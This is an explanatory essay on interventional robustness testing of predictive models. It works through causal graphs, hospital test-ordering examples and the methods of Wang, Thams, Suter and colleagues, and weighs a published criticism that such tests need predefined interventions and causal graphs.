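# Interventional robustness and causal graphs: why the tests need predefined interventions, and why the causal structure is often unavailable

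## The claim and the ideas it rests on

A predictive model is interventionally robust if its behaviour or performance holds up when a particular cause of its data changes, such as the age of the patients or the scanner that takes the images. The idea belongs to machine learning, but its vocabulary comes from the study of causation. Many of the examples come from medicine, because hospitals differ a great deal in whom they treat, whom they test and what they record.

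### A model that relies on the doctor's order

The running example in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) is a model that estimates whether a patient has a certain disease. Its inputs are the patient's age, whether a doctor has ordered a particular laboratory test, and the result if there is one. The order is informative even before the result comes back, because doctors mostly test people they already suspect of being ill. If the hospital changes its policy and doctors begin to order the test for everyone who comes in, the order still appears in the same field of the record, but it no longer singles out the patients they suspect of being ill.

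Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease. Under the old policy, doctors order the test for 80 of the 100 sick patients and 90 of the 900 healthy ones. Of the 170 patients with an order, 47% are sick, compared with about 2.4% (20 of 830) of those without one. In a model fitted to these records, an order would strongly predict disease. Under the new policy, all 1,000 patients have an order, so the chance of disease among patients with an order falls to 10%. Leaving age and test results aside, a model that still assigned these patients a 47% risk would overstate their risk almost fivefold.

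This is a distribution shift, a difference between the data developers used to build or test a model and the data the model receives in use. Such shifts can also have causes other than a policy. In April 2020 the University of Michigan paused the alerts of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used warning system for sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection), after nurses reported too many alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* offers the arrival of COVID-19 patients as a possible explanation, though it adds that even accurate alerts can disrupt a hospital short of resources. The patients had changed in Michigan, whereas in the laboratory case only the doctors' behaviour is different.

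Real records contain the signal the example depends on. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) examined 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals to see whether orders for each of 272 common laboratory tests predicted three-year survival. The presence of an order was predictive for 233 of the tests, regardless of the result. An order was usually associated with higher odds of death, but for 22 tests, including some typical of routine check-ups, it was associated with lower odds.

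The evidence suggests that a change in ordering harms a model less than it does in the invented example. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, studied a sepsis model that they had built from emergency department records at one hospital, where doctors ordered a laboratory test for 11% of patients. At a second hospital in the same network, with similar patients and a similar rate of disease, doctors ordered it for 23%. The model was less accurate there, but they judged the loss from a doubled ordering rate to be small. In their analysis, the greater danger was at hospitals that test widely instead of selectively, where a test order is no longer linked to disease. However, accuracy can hide a model's failures here because sepsis occurred in only 2.1% of the encounters at the first hospital. A model that never raised an alarm would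 have been right 97.9% of the time.

For sepsis, the usual example is lactate, a substance in the blood that doctors measure when they suspect the condition. *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* describes the same scenario with lactate orders, which signal sepsis until a new policy makes them more frequent and the model's performance drops. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. They ran version 2 of the Epic model silently in the Mass General Brigham hospitals, over 198,494 encounters. Under the definition of sepsis most common in research, the model had a 0.89 probability of scoring a random encounter with sepsis above a random one without. When they counted only predictions from before the first lactate order, the figure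 fell to 0.75, so some of the model's apparent skill may come from predictions made after a doctor already suspected sepsis. But a second measure, which summarises how often alarms are correct, rose from 0.24 to 0.38 in the same comparison, and cutting off predictions at the first order for blood cultures produced no drop. No hospital in the study changed its testing policy either, so the result is consistent with the worry but doesn't confirm it.

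### Causal graphs and mechanisms

A causal graph is a diagram of variables with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect and no cycles. A plausible graph for the laboratory case has these arrows:

- age → disease
- age → order
- disease → order
- disease → result
- order → result

The causal parents of a variable are its direct causes, so the parents of the order are age and disease. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) states explicitly that whether a cause is direct depends on which variables someone has chosen to include. For example, a doctor sees only symptoms, such as a fever or a complaint, and not the disease itself. If the graph included symptoms, they would sit between disease and order, and the arrow from disease to order might disappear.

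Each variable also has a mechanism, the rule or conditional probability by which it takes its value given its causal parents. The mechanism of the order is P(order | age, disease), the chance that a doctor orders the test for a patient of a given age who does or does not have the disease. Multiplying the mechanisms together gives the probability of any complete patient record:

P(age, disease, order, result) = P(age) × P(disease | age) × P(order | age, disease) × P(result | disease, order)

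The new testing policy replaces only P(order | age, disease). Ordering more tests does not change how often people fall ill or how the laboratory reads their blood. But P(disease | order) has fallen from 47% to 10%. This is the probability of a cause given its effect, not one of the mechanisms in the product, and by Bayes's rule it depends on how doctors choose whom to test. So a prediction about the disease can go wrong even though nothing about how the disease arises has changed.

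The same can be true of prescriptions. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts severe dementia two years ahead, with a prescription for the Alzheimer's drug donepezil among its inputs. In a clinic that reserves the drug for advanced symptoms, a prescription is a much stronger sign that severe dementia is near than in one that prescribes it at the first signs. A model trained in the first clinic would therefore raise false alarms in the second.

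Age is also a confounder in the laboratory graph, meaning a common cause of two variables that makes them correlated even if neither causes the other. Older patients have the disease more often, and doctors may also test them more readily, so test orders and disease would be somewhat correlated even if doctors could not spot the disease. Age is recorded, so an analyst can adjust for it by comparing patients of the same age. Frailty that a doctor notices but nobody records is harder to adjust for. Subbaswamy and colleagues therefore state that a ordering rate recalculated by their method represents a real change of policy only if the recorded variables are sufficient to adjust for confounding between the order and whatever it affects.

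### Seeing a value and setting it

Hospital records are observational data, meaning data recorded without anyone intervening on the variables. They reflect both the patients' health and the habits of the people who treat them. Agniel and colleagues point out that a patient may have a raised white blood cell count, but nobody will know unless a physician orders the test.

A value observed in such data arose in the ordinary way and carries information about its causes. Setting the value overrides those causes, so it no longer carries that information. The computer scientist Judea Pearl marks the difference with a "do" operator. P(disease | order) is the probability of disease among patients who got an order, and P(disease | do(order)) is the probability when somebody imposes the order regardless of the patient's condition. In the invented hospital, these probabilities are 47% and 10%. On the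 graph, setting the order means deleting the arrows that point into it.

In the Boston records, patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 a.m. had a lower three-year survival rate (85.4%) than patients with an abnormal count at 4 p.m. (93.0% if the count was low, 91.4% if it was high). Agniel and colleagues explain that doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night, and that the hour of the test has no effect on health. A hospital that moved all its blood tests to the afternoon would therefore save no lives, and the hour of the test would no longer help predict survival.

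Few real policies fix a value for everyone. A new guideline might lead doctors to test 90 of the 100 sick patients and 450 of the 900 healthy ones, so that patients with a test order would have a 17% chance of disease. Age and disease still influence the order, so all the arrows remain, but the mechanism is different. The definition of an intervention has to cover such cases, so it includes any change to one or more mechanisms that leaves the others as they were. *Provable Guarantees on the Robustness of Decision Rules to Causal Interventions* (Wang, Lyle and Kwiatkowska, 2021) uses a definition of this kind and mentions a hospital's new prescription policy as an example. An intervention doesn't have to be a planned experiment, and a move to another country can count as one if it changes some mechanisms and leaves the rest unchanged.

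Butler and colleagues use a fictional story to argue for considering causes rather than only comparing the old data with the new. A sepsis model works well at the hospital where researchers developed it and badly at another. The investigators see that the inputs are distributed differently at the two sites, so they try a standard statistical repair, which gives more weight to training patients who resemble the new ones. It barely helps. The hospitals use different monitoring equipment, which would produce different readings for the same patient, and the right remedy is to recalibrate the measurements. Several causes could have produced the same statistical shift, and those causes called for different repairs. Causal reasoning also lets developers think about a shift before it happens, but somebody has to specify which shifts to expect, and that knowledge will usually have to come from experts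 in the field.

### The claim in five premises

That requirement is where the criticism begins. Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, discuss how to test large, adaptable models trained on biomedical or healthcare data. Their article appeared in the journal *npj Digital Medicine* in August 2025. It compares the interventional approach with the adversarial one, in which testers search within a set distance of an input for altered versions that make the model fail, and it finds both wanting. What it holds against interventional tests comes to five premises:

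1. An interventional robustness test requires interventions that someone has defined in advance.
2. It also requires a causal graph that corresponds to those interventions.
3. Such a graph is not immediately available for every task.
4. The theoretical guarantees generally depend on the asymptotic limit, in which the amount of data, or the number of environments sampled, grows without bound.
5. The guarantees do not necessarily turn into effective robustness in the varied and particular settings where specialised fields use their models.

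Xian and colleagues assert all five points in two sentences and do not argue them at length. The article is a short Comment, and the criticism introduces their own proposal to build tests from a written list of the situations that matter for a given task. For the sentence about guarantees, they cite two works that evaluate language models on clinical decisions and on conversations with patients, but neither examines causal guarantees. The premises may well still be true, but each needs testing against the technical literature.

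Their wording is cautious, which makes some of the premises easy to grant but not very informative. The statement that graphs are not available "for every task" is true if even one task lacks a ready-made graph. Someone choosing a test will want to know how often a usable graph is missing and how much harm a rough one does. Butler and colleagues write that graphs of real systems are often misspecified or incomplete, but also that some researchers in epidemiology draw them routinely. The premises about guarantees do not depend on the premises about graphs. For example, a hospital might have a perfect graph of its laboratory testing and still have too few patients for a theorem about unlimited data to be of much use.

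## What interventional robustness is and how it is measured

Premises 1 and 2 concern what an interventional test needs, which is easiest to judge from what the test calculates. Researchers have defined interventional robustness precisely in at least two ways. One measures how often a classifier could make mistakes, and the other measures how far a neural network's internal features could move.

### The worst case over an intervention set

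Wang and colleagues start from a causal Bayesian network, which is a causal graph with a probability table for each variable's mechanism. They add the classifier to the graph as another variable, with its inputs as parents. Its table contains only zeros and ones because a trained classifier always gives the same output for the same inputs. The classifier's mistakes then have probabilities, like any other event in the network. A false negative, for example, is the event that the classifier predicts "healthy" and the patient is sick.

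The tester then chooses a bad event e and an intervention set I, meaning the collection of interventions to test against, fixed before the test. Each intervention turns the network N into an altered network N′. The interventional robustness problem is to compute

IntRob(I, e) = max P_N′(e), over all N′ in I

Interventional robustness is the highest probability of a bad event under any intervention in a predefined set, so a lower number is better despite the name. The tester can also set a threshold, such as 10%, and call the classifier robust if this probability is at or below it.

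Wang and colleagues allow two types of intervention. A parametric intervention changes the probabilities in a variable's table but not its parents. For example, a guideline might lead doctors to test half of their healthy patients instead of a tenth. A structural intervention also changes which variables are the parents, as long as the graph still has no cycles. If doctors began to consider a patient's insurance before ordering a test, insurance would become a parent of the test order. In most of their examples, the tester names only the variables whose mechanisms may change, and the intervention set contains every possible table for those variables.

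Setting a variable to one value for everybody, as Pearl's do operator does, is a special case of a parametric intervention. Testing only these special cases can miss the worst intervention, although there are far fewer of them to test. Suppose the invented hospital uses a crude rule that labels every patient with a test order as sick and everyone else as healthy. Under the old policy, the rule misclassifies 110 of the 1,000 patients (90 healthy people with an order and 20 sick people without one). It misclassifies 900 if doctors test everyone and about 100 if they test no one. If they test all the healthy patients and none of the sick ones, it misclassifies all 1,000. No hospital would adopt that policy, and Thams and colleagues use it as an example of an implausible worst case. The definition still includes it unless the tester rules it out.

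Wang and colleagues give a less absurd example, in which an insurer offers low premiums based on a driver's age, car and driving classes. The bad event is that a driver with a low premium has an accident, and the threshold for its probability is 10%. Fixing the same car and the same class attendance for all drivers raises the probability to 6.35% at most, so the premium rule would pass a test limited to such changes. The true maximum is 12.6%, which occurs when everyone takes a class, young drivers buy budget cars and older drivers buy luxury ones. A shortcut that estimates the effect of each change separately and adds the results gives 8.6%, so the rule would wrongly pass that test too.

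*Self-Evolving Cognitive Framework via Causal World Modeling for Embodied Scientific Intelligence* (2026) uses an average rather than a worst case. It defines "causal intervention robustness" as the share of imposed actions for which a system's prediction is close to the actual outcome. A system that failed after one action in a hundred would score 0.99, however large its error on that action. *Robust Optimization in Causal Models and G-Causal Normalizing Flows* (2025) reports a curve of worst-case error against intervention strength, which shows changes that a single worst-case figure would hide. In its experiment, a model that used every available variable benefited from the extra information under weak interventions, but its worst-case error rose quickly as the interventions grew stronger.

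### How the upper bound works

Trying every intervention is rarely possible. Wang and colleagues prove that the problem is essentially as hard as a standard one in Bayesian networks, finding the most probable combination of values for some of the variables, for which nobody knows a method that is always fast. They therefore compute an upper bound and a lower bound on the worst case. The upper bound takes five steps:

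1. Translate the network and the classifier into logical formulas, join them, and compile the result into one arithmetic circuit. This is a diagram of additions and multiplications, with probabilities at the bottom and the probability of the bad event at the top.
2. Arrange the circuit so that the parents of each changeable variable take their values higher up than the variable itself.
3. At the bottom, replace every probability in the tables of the changeable variables with 1, and give the value 0 to anything that contradicts the bad event.
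4. Work upwards, multiplying and adding as usual. Where an addition combines the possible values of a changeable variable, take the largest branch instead of the sum.
5. Read the upper bound off the top.

The crude rule shows why this works. Leaving age aside, the ordinary calculation of its error goes through the sick patients and then the healthy ones:

0.1 × (0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1) + 0.9 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0) = 0.11

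The numbers 0.8 and 0.1 are the chances of an order for a sick and a healthy patient, and each 0 or 1 records whether the rule is wrong. If the ordering policy may change, the sums in brackets become maxima:

0.1 × max(0, 1) + 0.9 × max(1, 0) = 1

Taking the larger branch is equivalent to letting an opponent decide whom to test. The opponent makes only all-or-nothing choices, which loses no generality because some all-or-nothing policy always attains the worst case.

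The second step matters because the opponent has to know whether a patient is sick before choosing whether to order the test. If the circuit fixed that choice first, the calculation would compare testing everyone with testing no one and return 0.9, which is below the true worst case and so is not an upper bound.

The method can also produce a bound that is too high. This can happen when a circuit fixes the values of variables that are not parents of the changeable one before it reaches the maximum. The opponent can then treat two patients differently even though no real policy in the set could distinguish them. For a safety test, this error is better than a bound that is too low, because a classifier that passes with the higher bound would also pass with the true value for that network.

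For the lower bound, a second algorithm searches for a damaging intervention. At each step, it changes the one row of one table that most raises the probability of the bad event, and it stops when no single change raises it further. It may stop before it finds the worst intervention, but the worst case is at least as bad as any intervention it finds.

### The car-insurance case

The main case study uses a larger insurance network that other researchers published in 1997. A company wants to predict whether the medical cost of a customer's claim will be above or below a thousand. Its classifier, a simple type called naive Bayes, uses the customer's age, driving history and make of car. The company worries most about false negatives, where it predicts a low cost but pays a high one.

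Customers who want a cheaper premium may adapt. They might hide past accidents, choose another car, or change the cushioning that protects people inside it. Wang and colleagues model these adaptations as structural interventions because customers know things that the original graph doesn't connect to their choices. Someone buying a car knows their own age, for instance. The bounds are as follows, as percentages of all customers:

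| What customers can change | False negatives | High medical costs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5% | 7.2% |
| Driving history | at most 7.2% | at most 7.2% |
| Make of car | at most 5.7% | at most 10.0% |
| Cushioning | at most 6.1% | at most 12.9% |
| Driving history and make of car | at most 10.0% | at most 10.0% |
| Driving history and cushioning | at most 12.9% | at most 12.9% |
| Make of car and cushioning | at most 13.0% | at most 13.9% |
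| All three | at most 13.9% | at most 13.9% |

Before anyone adapts, the classifier misses about a third of the high-cost customers (2.5% of all customers, out of 7.2%). If customers can alter their driving history, it can miss all of them. Wang and colleagues traced this to a flaw in the classifier, which predicts a low cost whenever the driving history is "None", regardless of age and car. Driving history has no causal influence on medical costs in the graph, so the share of high-cost customers stays at 7.2% when customers alter it. The bound is exact here because false negatives would reach 7.2% if every customer presented a history of "None".

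Downgrading the cushioning raises the number of false negatives for a different reason. Cushioning isn't an input to the classifier and doesn't affect any of the inputs, so a customer who downgrades it gets the same prediction as before. But accidents now cause more expensive injuries, so some customers who were correctly predicted to have low costs now have high ones. Each of them adds a false negative, because the classifier lacks information that has become more important.

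So the worst-case figure combines two kinds of problem, and a company that saw only the totals could easily choose the wrong fix. It should make the classifier rely less on driving history, but for cushioning it needs to collect more data. The two columns are also maximised separately, so two figures in the same row may come from different interventions. Dividing 6.1 by 12.9 therefore would not give the share of expensive customers that the classifier misses when cushioning changes.

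### How close the bounds are

When customers can change the make of car and the cushioning, the worst case lies between 11.8% and 13.0%. Wang and colleagues report no lower bound for all three variables together, so 13.9% is only an upper bound, and the true worst case may be lower. In a parametric test on the same network, six variables could change, which allowed about 10³⁶ interventions. The bounds were 32.8% and 34.3%. On a network about liver disease, the upper and lower bounds on false negatives matched to every digit reported.

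The largest absolute gap between the lower and upper bounds in the experiments was 3.1 percentage points, for false positives on a network called child (27.6% to 30.7%). The bounds were loosest in relative terms on another network, andes. One lower bound on its false negatives was 0.14%, the same as without any intervention, and the upper bound was 0.25%, so the interventions may not increase false negatives.

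Computing each bound took no more than a few seconds, although compiling the largest network beforehand took 13 minutes. One circuit can be reused for many intervention sets if its variables are in a suitable order. The problems were small by current standards, with classifiers that had between 3 and 16 inputs, and the method needs the classifier in the form of a logical circuit. The guarantee covers only the calculation, so the bound may not hold for the real system if the graph or its probabilities are wrong.

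### A score for learned representations

A neural network may turn an image into a short list of numbers, called features or a representation, which other models then use instead of named variables such as age or driving history. Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2019) proposed the interventional robustness score for such features in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*. Their example is a robot that has to grasp objects, and so needs features that track an object's shape and stay the same when only its colour changes.

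The calculation involves a group of features L, the factors I that those features should capture, and the nuisance factors J that should not affect them. It has four steps:

1. Set the factors in I to some values, such as "cube", and find the average value of the features.
2. Keep those values, set the nuisance factors as well, and measure how far the average moves.
3. Take the largest such movement over all settings of the nuisance factors.
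4. Average these largest movements over the settings of I, weighted by how often each one occurs.

Suter and colleagues call the result EMPIDA, for expected maximal post-interventional disagreement. To put it on a scale from 0 to 1, they divide it by the largest movement that occurs when all the factors are free to vary:

IRS(L | I, J) = 1 − EMPIDA(L | I, J) / EMPIDA(L | ∅, all factors)

A score of 1 means that changing the nuisance factors does not change the features. The score takes the worst case over the nuisance factors and averages over the factors of interest, while Wang and colleagues' definition takes the maximum over everything in the set.

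Suppose there are only cubes and balls, in red and blue, with all four combinations equally common. One feature has the value 1.0 for a red cube, 0.8 for a blue cube, 0.2 for a red ball and 0 for a blue ball. Cubes average 0.9, and fixing the colour moves that average by 0.1 in either direction. The same holds for balls, which average 0.1. The average across all objects is 0.5, and the largest deviation from it is also 0.5, so the feature is fairly robust for shape, with a score of 1 − 0.1/0.5 = 0.8. If the feature was meant to capture colour, with shape as the nuisance, fixing the shape would move the average by 0.4 and the score would be only 0.2.

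The "do" in these averages matters when factors are correlated. Suter and colleagues imagine a 3D printer that produces certain shapes mostly in certain colours. Suppose it printed equal numbers of cubes and balls, with 90% of cubes and 10% of balls in red and the rest in blue. A feature that was 1 for cubes and 0 for balls would average 0.9 among red objects and 0.1 among blue ones, so it would seem to depend on colour. Setting the colour without changing the mix of shapes gives an average of 0.5 for both colours, which correctly shows that colour has no effect on the feature.

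To estimate such averages from ordinary data, Suter and colleagues have to assume that no factor causes another, though factors may have common causes, like the printer. This assumption is reasonable for the shape and colour of a toy, but it fails in the laboratory example, where disease causes test orders, so the score can't be applied directly to patient records. The method also requires the true value of every factor for each image, which is usually available only in simulations and controlled experiments.

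It also needs a lot of data. The running time grows linearly with the number of images, but the number of combinations to cover grows exponentially with the number of factors. Suter and colleagues say the estimates usually work well for groups of one to three factors. Their algorithm takes its maximum only over combinations that occur in the data, so if the printer never made a blue ball, the score would not reflect how badly the feature behaved on blue balls.

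Suter and colleagues computed the score for five methods of learning representations, using images that varied in shape, size, orientation and position. The scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.72. β-TCVAE scored highest, but it came last on an older measure based on how useful each feature is for predicting each factor, and joint first on another based on shared information. The older measures can miss a feature's lack of robustness. One feature from a different method tracked size well, ranking in the top 18% of features on the first measure and the top 33% on the second. It ranked in the bottom 4% for interventional robustness because its value could change a lot when an object of the same size moved or turned.

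The score is still in use. *Variational decomposition autoencoding improves disentanglement of latent representations* (2026) includes it as the interventional measure in a core set of four. However, the score measures whether features stay stable, not whether they allow correct predictions. A hospital could treat the scanner as the nuisance factor and find that certain features barely respond to it, but would still have to check whether those features help with diagnosis.

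### How adversarial and distance-based tests differ

A model F passes an adversarial test at an input x if no small change to x alters its prediction, so that F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ within a distance ε of x. The report *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* notes that researchers study these artificial changes more often than real distribution shifts. Wang and colleagues object that many such tests ignore the possibility that changing the input also changes the correct answer. For example, a different diagnosis might be correct if the patient were thirty years older.

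Distributionally robust evaluation deals with whole populations. Singh, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Under Adversarial and Interventional Shifts*, set its formula beside the interventional one. Both take the highest expected loss over a set of possible distributions Q, and they differ in what the set contains:

- Distance-based: every Q with D(Q ‖ P) ≤ δ, where P is the original distribution and D measures how far Q is from it.
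- Interventional: every Q that results from changing the chosen mechanisms of P.

A distance-based test therefore needs no causal graph, which makes it attractive if premise 3 is right and graphs are often missing. Its drawback appears when two models make equally many mistakes for different reasons. The crude rule for the invented hospital, which labels every patient with an order as sick, is wrong about 11% of patients. Suppose a second rule uses only age and labels the 100 oldest patients as sick, and 45 of them are. It is wrong about the other 55 and about the 55 younger patients who are sick, so its error is also 11%.

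One of the distance measures that Singh and colleagues describe limits how much more common any type of patient may become. With a limit of two, the worst Q doubles the share of patients about whom the rule is wrong.

| Test | Order rule | Age rule |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 11% wrong | 11% wrong |
| Adversarial: age changes by up to a year, test result by a little | No prediction changes | Predictions change near the age limit |
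| Distance-based: any type of patient up to twice as common | Up to 22% wrong | Up to 22% wrong |
| Distance-based: any type of patient up to ten times as common | Up to 100% wrong | Up to 100% wrong |
| Interventional: any testing policy | Up to 100% wrong | 11% wrong |

The order rule does better on the adversarial test, even though it is the rule that fails when the hospital starts testing everybody. The adversarial test makes only slight changes to the inputs, and a yes-or-no field can't change slightly, so the order stays the same. The testers could allow the order to flip, and the order rule would then fail on every patient, but they still wouldn't know whether anything in the hospital could flip it for hundreds of patients at once.

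With this distance, a rule's result depends only on its original error rate, so the distance-based test cannot separate the rules. Choosing another limit doesn't help. Testing everyone makes healthy patients with an order ten times as common (900 instead of 90), so the limit must be at least ten to include that policy. At ten, the set also contains populations that no testing policy could produce, such as one made up entirely of the patients a rule gets wrong, and every model with an error rate of 10% or more fails completely. Only the interventional test shows that the age rule is safe from changes in testing, because it holds age and disease fixed while the orders change.

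Some methods combine the two approaches. Singh and colleagues criticise purely interventional sets for allowing shifts of any size, which can make a model too cautious. They keep the causal restriction on which variables may change and add a limit on how much those variables may shift. The changing variables can't have parents in the causal graph, so their method could handle a shift to a rural hospital with older patients but not a new testing policy.

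The conditional method of Subbaswamy and colleagues can handle testing policies, but a limit that looks moderate may rule out very few of them. Thams and colleagues show this in a simulation where doctors test 73% of sick patients and 27% of healthy ones. The evaluator keeps a fixed share of each group, selecting the patients who make the model look as bad as possible. If the share is 20%, the evaluator can keep only healthy patients who were tested and sick patients who were not, which reproduces the absurd policy of testing every healthy patient and no sick ones.

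Which of the two rules appears more robust also depends on which mechanism the tester varies. Suppose instead that the hospital starts serving only patients above the age limit, and that doctors still order tests for sick and healthy patients at the old rates, regardless of age. The age rule would label everyone as sick and be wrong about 55% of them. The order rule would be wrong about 14.5%, so a tester who had put age rather than testing policy in the intervention set would have recommended the order rule.

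## Why the interventions must be chosen in advance

The ranking of the order rule and the age rule reverses when the tester varies the hospital's patients instead of its testing policy. The ranking can change because IntRob(I, e) is a maximum over the intervention set I. That maximum has no value until I is specified, so premise 1 is true of any test that reports a worst case. If the set contains no changes, the result is the ordinary error rate. Adding interventions can raise that result but never lower it, so a developer can get a better score by leaving some out.

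Interventional tests need predefined interventions, which Xian and colleagues count against them, but the alternatives also require choices in advance. An adversarial test needs a distance ε, a distance-based test needs a limit δ, and the test that Xian and colleagues propose instead needs a list of situations. Some of these choices are easier to judge than others. A doctor can say whether the hospital might start testing half of its healthy patients, but very few people could say whether next year's patients will lie within a statistical distance of 0.1 from this year's.

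### Limits on the size of a change

If the testing policy can change without limit, the worst policy for the order rule tests every healthy patient and no sick one. Thams and colleagues exclude such policies by describing each change with a few numbers and limiting how large those numbers can be. They call the resulting set of allowed changes a parametric robustness set.

They work with log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p. In the invented hospital, the odds that a sick patient gets a test are 4 to 1 (log-odds of 1.39), and for a healthy patient they are 1 to 9 (log-odds of −2.20). A new testing policy adds something to these numbers:

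P_δ(order | age, disease) = σ(η(age, disease) + s(disease; δ))

Here η is the log-odds under the old policy, and σ turns log-odds back into a probability. The shift function s gives the amount to add to the log-odds for each type of patient. Its parameters δ set the size of the change, and δ = 0 leaves the policy unchanged. Because the shift is added to the log-odds, the result is a valid probability however large the shift is.

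The simplest shift function adds the same amount for everyone. Adding 1 raises the testing rate from 80% to 92% for sick patients and from 10% to 23% for healthy ones. A more flexible function adds δ₁ for sick patients and δ₀ for healthy ones, and the tester limits the total with a bound λ, so that √(δ₀² + δ₁²) ≤ λ. With the flexible function, the order rule's worst case depends heavily on λ:

| Bound λ | Sick patients tested in the worst case | Healthy patients tested in the worst case | Patients misclassified |
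|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (old policy) | 80% | 10% | 11% |
| 1 | 78% | 23% | 23% |
| 2 | 77% | 45% | 43% |
| 4 | 65% | 85% | 80% |
| None | 0% | 100% | 100% |

A bound of 4 is clearly too loose, since it includes cases where doctors test healthy patients more often than sick ones. But the hospital's records aren't enough to decide whether the bound should be 1 or 2, and the worst case is nearly twice as bad at 2. Someone who knows the hospital has to judge whether doctors there might ever test 45% of their healthy patients.

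The choice of shift function also matters. A function that adds the same amount for everyone cannot produce the absurd policy, because sick patients remain more likely to get a test. As the amount grows, the policy approaches testing everybody, and the order rule's error approaches 90%.

Thams and colleagues suggest that users design the limits in rounds. If the worst case is a policy that no hospital would adopt, users can restrict how differently the policy may treat sick and healthy patients and run the test again. This is sensible, but it also lets a developer keep tightening the limits until the model passes. Developers should exclude a policy because it is implausible, and they should be able to say so without looking at the score.

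The method can handle more complicated changes than these. The shift can depend on age, and several mechanisms can shift at once, for example if the hospital gets older patients and also changes its testing policy. The old mechanism can have any form for categorical variables, such as yes-or-no answers, but for continuous variables such as blood pressure it has to belong to a broad class of distributions that includes the normal distribution.

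### Estimating the worst case from existing data

Nobody has data from a policy that the hospital has not adopted. Thams and colleagues therefore estimate the expected loss, a measure of how bad the predictions are on average, from the records that already exist. For a change that adds the same δ for everyone, their approximation is a quadratic:

loss(δ) ≈ loss(0) + G × δ + ½ × H × δ²

To find G, the analyst groups patients by age and disease, calculates the covariance between the loss and the test order within each group, and averages these covariances. Each covariance shows whether the model does worse on patients in that group who had the test. H is a similar average of the squared difference between each order (counted as 0 or 1) and the rate expected under the old policy. The analyst can calculate both from ordinary records because doctors already test some patients and not other, similar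 ones, so the records show how the model performs on each.

For the order rule, leaving age aside and counting each misclassified patient as a loss of 1, G is 0.065 and H is 0.0744. The formula gives an error rate of 21.2% at δ = 1, where the true rate is 21.7%, and 38.9% at δ = 2, where the true rate is 40.9%. The approximation is poor for large shifts. At δ = 4 it gives 96.5% instead of 77.3%, and at δ = 5 it gives an error rate above 100%. Thams and colleagues prove a limit on the approximation error that is tighter for smaller shifts. The bound λ therefore keeps the policies plausible and the approximation reliable.

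In return, the approximation makes the search faster. Finding the worst point of the exact loss is a type of problem that no known method can always solve quickly. Specialised algorithms can efficiently find the highest point of a quadratic within a bound like λ, even with many parameters.

Thams and colleagues' simulated hospital shows why the set of interventions should specify the direction of a change as well as its size. Their model did slightly better when medical testing became a little more common and worse when it became much more common, but overall, a cut in testing did more damage than an increase. An evaluator who had read about hospitals that test too much, and so included only increases, would have missed the more harmful direction.

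### The face-image experiment

The main experiment uses a classifier that predicts gender from pictures of faces. Researchers often use this task to study bias in image models, though Thams and colleagues don't endorse it. They used synthetic faces so they could check their estimates against the truth. A generator trained on CelebA, a large collection of face photographs, produced each face from a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as baldness and lipstick, that followed a causal graph. The intervention set let the probability of each attribute change separately for every combination of its causal parents' values. This took 31 shift parameters, and the bound λ was 2.

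The classifier correctly classified 91.2% of the original faces. Thams and colleagues ran their search on 100 separate samples, and the shifts it found reduced accuracy to 87.4% on average. One typical shift raised the share of older women who were bald from 4.7% to 10.9% and cut the share of young men who were bald from 37.8% to 21.4%. It also made lipstick somewhat less common among women. The classifier had apparently learned to rely on these associations. Thams and colleagues also drew 400 random shifts of the same size, and none lowered accuracy as much as this one.

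With the bound at 8, the average drop was 23 percentage points, so the same classifier looks fairly robust under one bound and fragile under the other. But a bound of 8 is very permissive. If the whole allowance went to one probability, the share of older women who were bald could rise from 4.7% to 99%. Even a bound of 2 would let it reach 27%. A joint bound on 31 log-odds is convenient for optimisation but hard to picture, which weakens the advantage of interventional tests over statistical distances.

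Thams and colleagues compared their quadratic method with reweighting, which gives some of the existing examples more weight so that the data resemble the shifted population. Searching with reweighting took 2.14 seconds on average, compared with 0.01 for the quadratic method, and found a less damaging shift in 96% of the samples. It also underestimated accuracy under the shifts it chose, predicting 82.1% on average when the true figure was 88.9%. The two methods were about equally accurate when they estimated the effect of the same shift, chosen by the quadratic method. The problem seems to come from combining reweighting with a search, because reweighted estimates can be unstable and the search may choose a shift whose estimate happens to be far off.

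### What the set leaves out

Limits can also be too tight. Thams and colleagues warn of "false confidence" if the chosen shifts miss important changes in the real world, because the worst case may then be far too optimistic. The shifts in their own experiment change how common baldness or lipstick is, but not how a face with given attributes looks in a picture. A classifier could therefore pass the test and still fail when someone installs a new camera.

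The same problem arises in the invented hospital. If the chosen interventions changed only the testing policy, however drastically, the age rule would appear perfectly stable. The tests would not show how badly the rule does when the hospital serves only older patients, because that changes a different mechanism.

Thams and colleagues add that a small worst-case error doesn't show that a model is acceptable in other ways. For example, a model for medical images might depend implicitly on a patient's race, which could be ethically objectionable even if small shifts hardly affected the model's accuracy.

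Benhamza, Clausel and Tami found in *Counterfactual Robustness* (2025) that a test's result can depend on which variable the tester changes, even when the disturbance is the same. They studied three image generators that contain a causal graph and can redraw a picture with one variable set to a chosen value, such as a face with its eyes open. They corrupted the input pictures in 16 ways, including noise, blur and artificial snow, each at five strengths, and measured how much the redrawn pictures changed.

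One set of pictures showed a pendulum, a light and the pendulum's shadow. The generators were more robust to noise when Benhamza and colleagues fixed the shadow's position or length than when they fixed the pendulum's angle or the light's position. For faces, fixing the eyes gave the most robust results under noise, and fixing the gender or the smile gave the least. Benhamza and colleagues attribute the difference to the arrows that each intervention deletes. Fixing the shadow deletes the arrows into it from the angle and the light, whereas fixing the angle deletes none because the angle has no causal parents.

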